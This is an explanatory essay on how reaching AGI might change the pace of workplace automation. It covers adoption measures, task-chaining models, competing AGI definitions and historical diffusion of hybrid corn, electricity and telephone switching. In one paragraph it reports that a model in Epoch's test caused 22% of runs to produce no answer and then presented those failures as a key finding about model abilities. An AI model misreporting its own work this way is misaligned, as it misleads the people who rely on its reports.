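# How reaching artificial general intelligence could speed up automation, and how forecasts model the link

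## Capability, deployment and the time between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Definitions vary, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by years. Most public forecasts predict when such a system will first exist. Employers, workers and governments have more reason to care about a later date, when firms have automated much of their work. The gap between the two dates is the time that organisations such as insurers, hospitals and building firms would take to change how they work once a laboratory had AGI.

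The morning after AGI was achieved, almost nothing would have changed at an insurer, a hospital or a building firm. The insurer would still process claims with software it bought years ago, under the same regulator. The hospital's doctors would still hold the licences and be liable for mistakes. The building firm might hand over its cost estimates to AGI fairly early, but people would still have to pour the concrete. The dispute is over whether the existence of AGI would itself shorten the months or years before such organisations automate more of their work.

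### Three stages

Forecasters often predict different events under the same name. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, therefore separates three stages. "Capability existence" is when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. "Operational deployment" is when widely used products or work processes include that capability, but before society as a whole feels much effect. "Societal transformation onset" is when AI starts to have a measurable, large-scale effect on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

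Capability, deployment and transformation can be observed in different ways. A capability can exist without anyone outside the laboratory knowing. Sarma and colleagues doubt that even insiders could confirm it with controlled tests, because the broad real-world abilities that matter most are hard to verify in a laboratory. Deployment is visible in products and contracts, and transformation in economic statistics, which are published after a delay.

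Computer scientists tend to forecast capability, and economists tend to forecast economic change. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be right. The predictions conflict only if one assumes that less than fifteen years will separate the first AGI from its large effects on work. Neither prediction includes that assumption, and people rarely state it. The RAND review calls those who reject it "economic skeptics". They may expect AGI early or late, but they expect economic transformation in the 2040s or later. They disagree with other forecasters about the delay between AGI and its economic effects, so their views don't fit on a single scale from "soon" to "never".

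The history of electricity provides a starting guess for the time between capability and deployment. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against applying that figure to AI, because developers can distribute software almost instantly through the cloud and a capable enough system might help with its own deployment.

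The stages also apply to each capability separately. Firms are already deploying systems that fall short of AGI, so when a laboratory reaches AGI, some firms will have partly adjusted and others will not have started.

### Tasks, jobs and two kinds of delay

A task is one kind of activity within someone's work, such as summarising a claim file. A job is the bundle of tasks an employer gives to one person, along with responsibility for getting them right. Automation means a machine does the task, while augmentation means a person does it with the machine's help. The same technology can be used for either. If a claims adjuster asks a model for a summary, reads it and decides what to pay, the model has augmented the adjuster's work. If the insurer lets the same model read the file and pay the claim without human review, it has automated the task.

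Counting how many of a job's tasks AI can do gives only a rough idea of how much of the job it could take over. A model may fail at a task one time in three, or succeed at everything except the most important part of the job. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 therefore weighted each task by how often the company's model, Claude, succeeded at it and by how much it matters to the job. This changed the estimates of exposure to AI. After the weighting, Claude was proficient in large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects.

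General-purpose technologies such as electricity, computing and the internet have many uses across many industries, but they produce large gains only after people have developed other things to go with them. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, put AI in this class. They say the missing pieces are useful products, trained workers, changed organisations, and laws and norms that let companies adopt AI.

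The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and a particular firm, sector or country using it. The diffusion gap is the time between AI being able to do most knowledge work and AI actually doing a stated large share of it. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) starts the gap when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and ends it when AI does half of them. He gives even odds that the gap will last less than ten years.

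The diffusion gap starts when the capability exists, while an adoption lag starts only when a customer could buy the system. The diffusion gap therefore also includes any period in which the developer keeps the system to itself for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. If a laboratory withheld AGI for two years, the diffusion gap would be two years longer, but no insurer's adoption lag would change. The diffusion gap also covers only knowledge work, which leaves out most of what the building firm does.

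### Three measures of adoption

People who argue about how far AI has spread often have different measures in mind. One is the share of firms that use AI at all. Another is the share of tasks that AI can do, whether or not any firm uses it for them. The measure closest to what most people mean by automation is the share of task instances that AI does, where an instance is one occasion when somebody needs the task done.

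A hypothetical insurer's staff do 10,000 tasks a month, of 20 different kinds. Current models could do 12 of these kinds to the firm's standard. The firm pays for one model and uses it for two kinds, summarising claim files and writing letters to policyholders. Of the 1,500 summaries needed each month, staff use the model for 500 and check every one. Of the 1,000 letters, the model writes 100 routine ones, which nobody reads before they go out.

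There are several correct answers to how much AI this insurer has adopted. A survey of firms would count it as a user of AI, and a capability study would score it at 60%. AI plays some part in 6% of the insurer's work and does 1% of the work alone.

Now suppose that a laboratory reaches AGI overnight and the new system can do all 20 kinds of task. The capability score goes from 60% to 100%. The survey answer was yes and stays yes. The automated share stays at 1% until somebody at the insurer changes something. In symbols, the automated share is

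$$A = \sum_i w_i \, c_i \, u_i$$

where $w_i$ is the fraction of all the firm's task instances that belong to task $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if AI can do that task to standard and 0 if it cannot, and $u_i$ is the fraction of those instances that the firm leaves entirely to the machine. For the letters this gives 0.10 × 1 × 0.10, or 1%, and for every other task $u_i$ is zero. Crossing the threshold turns the remaining $c_i$ into ones. Whether it also moves the $u_i$, and how fast, is the whole question about the diffusion gap.

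Measured rates of AI adoption also depend on what is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by US Census Bureau researchers, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the firm figure with a survey of individuals, about 41% of whom reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of the gap comes from firm size, and some from employees who use AI on their own initiative at firms that have not adopted it.

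The wording of the survey question also affects measured AI use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". The Federal Reserve (2026) notes this change in its review of the data. A rise across that date therefore reflects both real growth and the broader question. Under the new wording, the share of firms reporting AI use stayed between 17% and 20% through early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

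None of these percentages measures how much work AI does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. About two thirds say they use it only to augment tasks, which implies that most AI-using firms have not automated any work with it.

The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for is harder to measure. In March 2026, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory proposed a measure called observed exposure. It identifies which of the tasks that language models could in theory speed up show automated use at work in Claude's usage data. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while 33% showed observed use, according to The Decoder (*Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption potential*). Fortune (2026) reported that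 the researchers attributed the difference to legal constraints and technical hurdles.

That comparison is useful, but neither number measures exactly the quantity in the formula. The 94% counts tasks that a model could speed up, which is a much weaker requirement than doing them unaided. The 33% counts kinds of task with significant use, so a task can qualify even if people still do most instances of it without a model. The 33% also excludes work that people do with other companies' models. No single source yet tracks capability, adoption and intensity of use together across the economy.

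Headline figures on AI use can easily mislead. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, observe that this includes transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor summarize the general point as "deployment is not diffusion", where "deployment" means only that a product offers the capability, a narrower sense than in the RAND review. For example, nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

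### Two answers

Views differ on how AGI would affect the $u_i$. One view is that AGI would remove the causes of delay, because it could do the scarce expert work of fitting itself into a firm, winning customers' trust and getting through regulation. The opposing view is that the delay comes from organisations and law, which do not change faster just because a model has become more capable.

*The real AI deploys itself*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, briefly makes the optimistic case that capable AI will be deployed quickly. It argues that enough skilled consultants, engineers and lobbyists can already overcome most obstacles to adoption, but that such people are in short supply. An AI that could do their jobs would end the shortage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in effect, that some obstacles are not caused by a shortage of labour. For example, they say society will not let an AI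 system run large experiments on people, so it cannot fully do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is.

It is hard to tell from today's adoption data which of these views is right. Sarma and colleagues note that quick uptake with little effect on aggregate statistics would be expected if integration were slow, but also in the early years of a technology that later transforms the economy. Those who expect rapid diffusion add that present systems cannot do the deployment work that AGI would do, so their adoption so far is weak evidence of how AGI would spread.

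Forecasters have to assume something about whether AGI would remove the obstacles to its own deployment, and many do so without saying it. Those who treat the arrival of AGI as the date when office jobs disappear assume that it would. Others add thirty years because electricity took about that long to spread, which assumes that AGI would face similar delays. A forecast can also vary the delay by industry, with a short one for insurers and a long one for building firms. This seems more sensible than a single number for the whole economy, though each delay then needs its own argument.

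## What counts as crossing the threshold, and who could tell

Any estimate of the delay between AGI and automation depends on when the delay starts. A technical crossing happens when an AI system first meets a stated standard in the laboratory. An economic crossing happens when a system becomes cheap and reliable enough for a particular firm to gain by giving it a particular task. A perceived crossing happens when potential buyers come to believe that the system is good enough.

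Suppose that in 2028 a laboratory builds a model that settles insurance claims as accurately as a good adjuster. The computing costs $40 a claim and an adjuster costs $25, so the insurer has no reason to switch. By 2030 the computing costs $5, but the insurer's managers remember a pilot that went badly in 2027 and don't try again until 2032. The insurer therefore adopts the model four years after it crossed the technical threshold. Adoption would have lost money for the first two years, so better information could have removed only the last two years of delay.

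A company can also pay for a system before it works, as the insurer would have done if a salesman had convinced its managers in 2027.

AI crosses the technical threshold on one date for each standard, but it crosses the economic threshold, where it becomes worth using, on a separate date for each task at each firm. Those dates vary because firms pay different wages and lose different amounts when something goes wrong.

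### Which crossing each definition describes

Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compares the main definitions of AGI, as do Sarma and colleagues. Most of these definitions describe crossing a technical threshold.

| Definition | Standard | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Economic, but without a price |
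| High-level machine intelligence | Machines match a typical human in most professions or, in another version, outperform humans at every task | Technical |
| AGI score | AI matches a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities | Technical |
| Top-expert AI | AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Technical |
| Drop-in worker | An employer can take the AI on like a remote employee, with no redesign of the work | Economic |

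A system that outperformed people but cost ten times their wages would satisfy the wording of OpenAI's charter, though few firms would buy it. Todd reads the charter more strictly, as requiring that employers prefer to hire the AI for almost any job. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the charter describes the state of the world as much as it describes an AI system, since no system can outperform people at work that society won't let it do.

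Expert surveys often use the term "high-level machine intelligence", which has two very different definitions. One requires a machine to outperform people at every task, which is much harder than the other's requirement of matching a typical worker in most professions. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for "full automation of labor". The 69-year gap is odd, because a machine that is better than people at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including economic deployment, and perhaps the respondents did too.

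The AGI score measures cognitive abilities rather than performance in jobs. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapt psychologists' tests of people to measure ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the score is a sum, a system could reach 90% and still be unable to learn anything on the job, which would rule it out for many jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues state that the score measures human-level AI and does not directly predict automation.

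Top-expert AI is the highest threshold in the table, and forecasts such as *AI 2027* use it. But the insurer does not need the world's best adjuster, and AI could become worth buying for most office work well before it matched the best experts at virtually everything. Anyone who measured the delay before automation from the date AI reached this threshold might find that much of the automation had already happened.

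In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a drop-in worker as an AI that an employer could hire for almost any remote job. Employers would not need to redesign the work around it, so it would cross an economic threshold as soon as its price was low enough. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that any AI agent will let firms skip testing it and fitting it into their operations.

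The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close to a test for a drop-in worker. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But freelance projects are easier to hand over than most employees' work, because a client has already written down what the job is and where it ends.

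None of these definitions covers the perceived crossing, although a firm buys when its managers believe a system works.

### Why gradual progress can cause a sudden switch

AI that improves steadily can still become worth using all at once, because many jobs consist of steps that must all go right. Take a job with 20 steps in which any mistake spoils the result. If AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of each other, its chance of getting the whole job right is

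$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If AI succeeds at each step 99.5% of the time, its chance of completing all 20 steps is $0.995^{20} \approx 0.90$. This improvement would look small on a test of single steps, but it raises AI's success rate on the whole job from about one in three to about nine in ten.

The result depends heavily on whether the AI catches its own mistakes. If it notices and fixes half of them, 95% reliability becomes 97.5%, and the job succeeds about 60% of the time.

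Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, built a theory of what a firm would do in this situation. In their model a firm can give AI a run of consecutive steps, which they call a chain, and have a worker check only the output of the last step. If the output is wrong, the worker starts the chain again. The expected human time is therefore

$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n}$$

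where $t$ is the time to instruct the AI and check the output once, and $q_i$ is the AI's chance of getting step $i$ right.

Suppose the 20-step job takes an adjuster 25 minutes by hand, while instructing the AI and checking the finished result takes 10. Suppose also that nobody can usefully check the work halfway. At 95% reliability per step, using the AI takes 28 minutes of the adjuster's time on average, so the insurer keeps doing the job by hand. At 96%, it takes 23 minutes, so the insurer hands over all 20 steps.

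The insurer saves only two minutes per job at that point, so the switch would barely show in its accounts, even though nobody now looks at 19 of the 20 steps. Larger savings come later, as reliability improves further. At 99.5%, the job takes 11 minutes. A sudden change in who does the work can therefore come well before a large change in productivity.

Demirer and colleagues call the points where a firm's best arrangement changes "reorganization thresholds". They also show that a firm may automate a step that AI does badly, so a list of the tasks AI does badly is a poor guide to which tasks people will keep. In one of their examples, AI succeeds at the middle step of three only 30% of the time, and a person could do that step on its own in less time. But giving AI all three steps takes 15.6 units of time, against 35.4 if each step goes to whoever does it faster. Interrupting the chain for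 the hard step would mean losing the time saved by having AI do a long earlier step that it does well.

The order of the steps also matters. In another example, a job has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. The firm uses no AI if the two kinds alternate, but uses it for both suitable steps if they are next to each other. The usual estimates of how much of a job AI could take over are based on counts of steps and don't account for their order.

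Some evidence suggests that real firms behave this way. Demirer and colleagues combined data on how people use Claude with two sets of workflows, one that practitioners documented and one that a language model put in order. In both sets, the steps AI carried out came in consecutive blocks more often than they would by chance. Workflows used less AI when the steps suited to it were scattered. This fits the theory, but it is evidence about which steps firms give to AI and doesn't show that firms switch suddenly as models improve.

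In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a related model of production, in which one bad part can ruin the whole. It is named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Growth economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies, where the tasks machines cannot do become weak links.

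Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to the tasks within a job. The qualities of the tasks multiply, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among them, so automating one task leaves more time for the others. Multiplication also tends to make the last task the most valuable one to automate. Suppose a product depends on three tasks, each of which a person does at a quality of 0.5 and a machine does at 1. The product's quality starts at 0.125. Automating the first task adds 0.125, the second adds 0.25, and the last adds 0.5. The last gain would be somewhat smaller if the worker had used the extra time to do the remaining task better than 0.5. But once a machine does the last task, the firm can also stop paying the worker.

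Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a firm may have to automate several tasks together or none of them, even if the machines improve smoothly. They also find that workers' income can rise while only some of their tasks are automated, because the tasks they still do become more valuable. If so, rising pay in an occupation would be weak evidence that it is safe from automation.

### Evidence that capability rises smoothly

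Both theories assume that machines improve smoothly and predict sudden changes in how firms use them. But AI's abilities might themselves arrive suddenly. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. In a "crashing wave", models go quickly from nearly always failing at a set of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", success rates climb gradually across most tasks at once.

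Mertens and colleagues wrote about 12,000 realistic examples of text-based work, drawn from a US government catalogue of occupations, and had five language models answer each one. People with experience in the occupation graded the answers without knowing that AI had written them. An answer passed if a manager could have used it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' pass rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Pass rates fell by only about 7 percentage points when tasks were ten times as long. The researchers therefore compare progress to a rising tide, with performance improving on short and long tasks together.

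This result does not fit the simple chain calculation. If a ten-hour task were ten one-hour tasks in a row, each with a 70% chance of success, AI would complete it about 3% of the time, far less often than Mertens and colleagues found. The design of their test may partly explain the difference. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and each answer was at most 700 words, so even a "ten-hour" task did not involve hours of opening files and using software. The research organisation METR, which tests AI mostly on programming and research tasks, found that success fell about four times as steeply as tasks got longer. The chain calculation probably fits an AI agent working through an insurer's computer systems better than it fits a model writing a memo.

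Even if AI improves gradually across many tasks, it can become economically useful fairly suddenly, because firms need a minimum success rate. In one study, the best models of mid-2024 could do tasks of about an hour and a half with a 60% success rate, but even by the end of the study, the best models could reach 80% only on tasks of about five minutes. The length of task that models could do at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. At that pace, models would be able to do tasks ten times as long at the same success rate nine months later. So AI could fall short of a firm's standard on nearly all tasks for years and then meet it on most of them within a year or two.

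The switch would look more gradual across the whole economy, since firms have different standards and chains of work. The newest models in the study are from August 2025, so its success rates are out of date. The finding about the shape of progress may hold for longer, because newer models in the sample improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks.

A lower price can also move AI across the threshold without any new capability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, costs considerably less than the previous version. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by the industry analysts Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), reports that Fable 5.2 is still too expensive for many tasks.

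### Whether anyone could observe AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody will be able to tell when AGI arrives. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. An explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and the bomb changed world politics almost at once. They don't expect AGI to have such an immediate effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor examine several kinds of definition and conclude that people can identify AGI only in retrospect. Some people define AGI by its effects on the economy, which a laboratory cannot test for because they depend on what everybody else does and become known only after AI has spread. Others define it by what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Researchers have no good way to observe that, and systems keep passing behavioural tests such as the Turing test without the understanding the tests were supposed to reveal. Most definitions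 rely on performance in controlled tests, but developers can improve a test score without making the system more useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 after training it to search the web and use other software as part of its reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called it "jagged AGI", meaning it was superhuman at some things and poor at others. Others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that these people disagreed because they had different kinds of work in mind. The gap between a general ability and a useful product is larger in some fields than in others, so a travel agent can find no use for a model that a programmer considers finished.

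By late 2026 the technical results were much stronger. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

In the same month, the research group Epoch AI published a test of six recent models on its own everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, a gap that does not appear in Epoch's index of benchmark results, where the two models roughly tie.

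*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes mistakes the models made in an earlier round of the test. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' responses that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 made a chart with far too much information on it, despite having many examples of Epoch's style. The best models averaged 65% in that round, but Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean the models were 65% of the way to automating the work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it.

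Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why no model passed any of them. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The task has therefore crossed the economic threshold at Epoch, but the published scores leave it out. Epoch is also a small research organisation whose work depends on judgement and taste, so results at an insurer, for example, might be quite different.

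Still, this evidence mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A model that can do research-level mathematics but cannot reliably plan a small experiment fits some people's idea of AGI and falls far short of other people's. The leading models are also uneven in different ways. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall on Epoch's index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

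But their argument is about a general threshold, and narrower ones can be easy to observe. Mathematicians can check a proof, which leaves about as little doubt as an explosion. A firm can also test whether AI does the firm's own tasks well enough, as Epoch did, if it is willing to spend staff time on grading. The laboratory is less able to judge this because it lacks the insurer's files and standards. So firms that test AI on their own work may spot an economic crossing early, while other firms will have to rely on announcements and reputation.

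### Claims that AGI is already here

Company announcements are a poor guide to whether AGI has been reached. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companies have strong incentives to declare that they have built it, since their valuations may depend partly on the promise of AGI. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI was here.

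People with no product to sell have also claimed that AGI has arrived. *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong essay from February 2026, makes the claim for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Its criteria for what it calls "minimum viable AGI" are that an AI can think, plan, achieve goals, and "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". The last criterion doesn't require success, which is what employers pay for. Commenters objected that the models were much weaker outside programming, and the author replied that the essay was not meant as a rigorous argument about what counts as AGI.

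Todd rejected similar claims in early 2026, arguing that on the most prominent definitions, AI was still worse than almost all humans at some mental tasks, such as managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days. The models also could not beat children at Pokémon. Some lists of AI's weaknesses go out of date quickly, and Pokémon was among the demonstrations when GPT-6 Astra came out later that year.

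Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", in November 2026. Mollick had already used "jagged AGI" for o3 in 2025. The term may well be accurate for both models, but they are so far apart in ability that no one can use it to tell when a delay between AGI and automation starts.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposes dropping the term "AGI". She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from a distance. Twenty years ago, AI was so far from meeting any definition of AGI that the differences between definitions hardly mattered. Current systems meet some definitions and fail others, so two people discussing what will happen "after AGI" may be picturing very different machines.

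Toner suggests that anyone who expects a big change should name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why. One example is fully automated AI research, which could make AI progress much faster. Another is AI as adaptable as a person, which could cause permanent job losses on a large scale. A third is AI that could maintain its own energy and chip supply, and so would no longer need people. These milestones could be reached years apart, and only adaptability directly affects how soon an insurer could automate its work.

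To be useful for forecasting automation, a milestone must specify cost as well as capability. Todd suggests AI that can do most economically important remote work for no more than a skilled person costs, although people could still disagree about what counts as "most". An individual firm can set a more exact threshold. For example, an insurer could specify a model that settles 95% of routine claims without correction for less than $25 each, and test the latest models against that standard every few months.

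## How long earlier technologies took to spread

A technology can take decades to become available and then spread quickly, so economists measure the two periods separately. Serious research on hybrid corn began in the early 1900s, but American farmers could not buy the seed in quantity until the early 1930s. Farmers in Iowa then switched to it almost entirely within about five years.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Since records rarely show when a country first used a technology, they inferred the date from later growth in its use. Use tends to grow fast just after adoption and then level off, so if it has already leveled off when the data begin, the model infers early adoption. They estimated that the United States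 adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, while Japan adopted them in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The method assumes that growth follows the American pattern everywhere, and it gave usable estimates for only about two thirds of the cases.

Adoption lags have shortened greatly over time. In the 2008 version of the study, Comin and Hobijn found that the lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. The speed-up began long before computers. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while the personal computer and the internet did so within 15 years. At 4.3 years per decade, a technology invented around 2000 would have had almost no lag, so the trend can't continue indefinitely.

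Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization. They put the average lag at 37 years for electric cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. But they measure the lag for electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973, and the lag for 4G from its commercial launch in 2009. They also count everyone within reach of a 4G signal, whether or not they use it. So some of the difference between electric cars and 4G comes from how they define the start and end of the lag.

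Even when a technology reaches a country after a short lag, people there may not use it much. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they use them.

Researchers often measure a technology's spread within a country or industry by the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, cites a study of 265 innovations in which most took between 15 and 30 years. Steam locomotives took 54 years, and hybrid corn took between 4 and 12, depending on the state. Because the range is so wide, an average is not much use without some idea of why some technologies spread slowly.

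### Hybrid corn and profit

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, gave the first influential answer. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of each area's corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed:

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

Here $K$ is the ceiling, $a$ sets the starting date and $b$ is the speed. If $b$ is 1, an area takes four years to go from 12% to 88% of its ceiling, and if $b$ is 0.5 it takes eight.

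Griliches found that profit explained much of the variation in when hybrid corn reached an area, how fast it spread there and where its use levelled off. Seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most seed, so hybrids reached 10% of corn land in parts of Iowa in 1936 and in parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20% nearly everywhere, so farmers on better land gained more bushels per acre and switched faster. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, use levelled off at 30 to 60% of the land because hybrid seed was not profitable on the rest.

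Farmers in the South started late because good southern hybrids did not appear until the mid-1940s. A hybrid that did well in Iowa often failed elsewhere, so breeders had to develop new ones for each locality. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) described hybrid corn as "a new method of innovating" rather than a single invention. Similarly, a general-purpose AI model may exist before an insurer has a version it can use with its own files.

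Even in Iowa, almost no farmers planted all their corn land with hybrids the first time they tried them. Farmers doubted the seed was any good, and a small trial let them test it at little expense.

Profit also explains the speed of adoption well for 12 industrial innovations reviewed in *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2018). The S-curve describes how many people adopt a technology, but *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that it fits badly once one also counts how intensively they use it. An S-curve fitted to the share of firms using AI may therefore not describe the share of work done by AI.

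### Electricity, computers and the J-curve

Power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. By 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) puts electricity's share at 10% in 1900 and 80% in 1930.

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". A steam-powered factory ran every machine from one engine. Owners stacked the floors around that engine and connected the machines to it with belts that all ran at the same speed, according to a History News Network column. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, and changed nothing else, gained little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which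 let managers arrange machines in the order of the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the change to separate motors over the half-century to 1930. Productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated after the First World War, and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes this to the new kind of factory.

David wrote about electricity to explain why computers had done little to raise measured productivity by 1990. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of his paper, the microprocessor was then about as old as the power station had been in 1900, and only about 10% of firms used computers. The personal computer reached most countries quickly by historical standards, but its economic effects took a long time to appear.

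However, *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) used more detailed data and found that labour productivity rose soon after electricity arrived, and that factories reorganised quickly too. It compared industries and counties between 1890 and 1940, using the fact that early hydroelectric plants helped some places more than others, and helped energy-intensive industries most. Damron also found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified became more productive than those who did not.

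Factories that adopted electric motors could gain quickly while the country gained slowly if most factories took decades to adopt them. In that case, most of the delay came before a factory installed the motors. The prospect of rebuilding may still have deterred owners, but these results weaken the case that a firm must wait decades to benefit from a new technology after committing to it.

Productivity statistics can also make a technology seem to take effect more slowly than it does. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to spend time on training, new software and new ways of working. Official statistics mostly don't count these investments as output, so measured productivity dips at first and rises later, when the investments start to raise output. The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph.

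Suppose an insurer's 100 employees settle 10,000 claims a month. It moves ten of them to redesigning the claims process, and the other 90 settle 9,000. Measured output per employee falls by 10%, which overstates the decline because the ten are building something valuable. When they finish, all 100 employees settle 12,000 claims. That is a 33% rise from the low point, which overstates the improvement. A dip like this doesn't prove that gains are coming, because a firm that wasted the ten employees' time would have the same figures at first.

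### The telephone operators

Telephone operators used to connect each call by asking the caller for a number and plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that could make the connection. American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which dominated the US telephone industry for most of the twentieth century, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978.

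Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, investigated why AT&T took nearly ninety years to automate the work of its telephone operators, though it had good reasons to. The company had capital, made its own equipment and knew about the machines. Each new subscriber also made the operators' work more complex, because $Q$ subscribers can be paired in $Q(Q-1)/2$ ways. A city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. By 1930 the industry employed nearly 190,000 operators. One observer warned that AT&T would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

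Automatic telephone switching was not good enough for part of its first thirty years. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. Machines did not match operators for speed and accuracy until around 1917, when AT&T began to recommend them for large cities. Its engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators.

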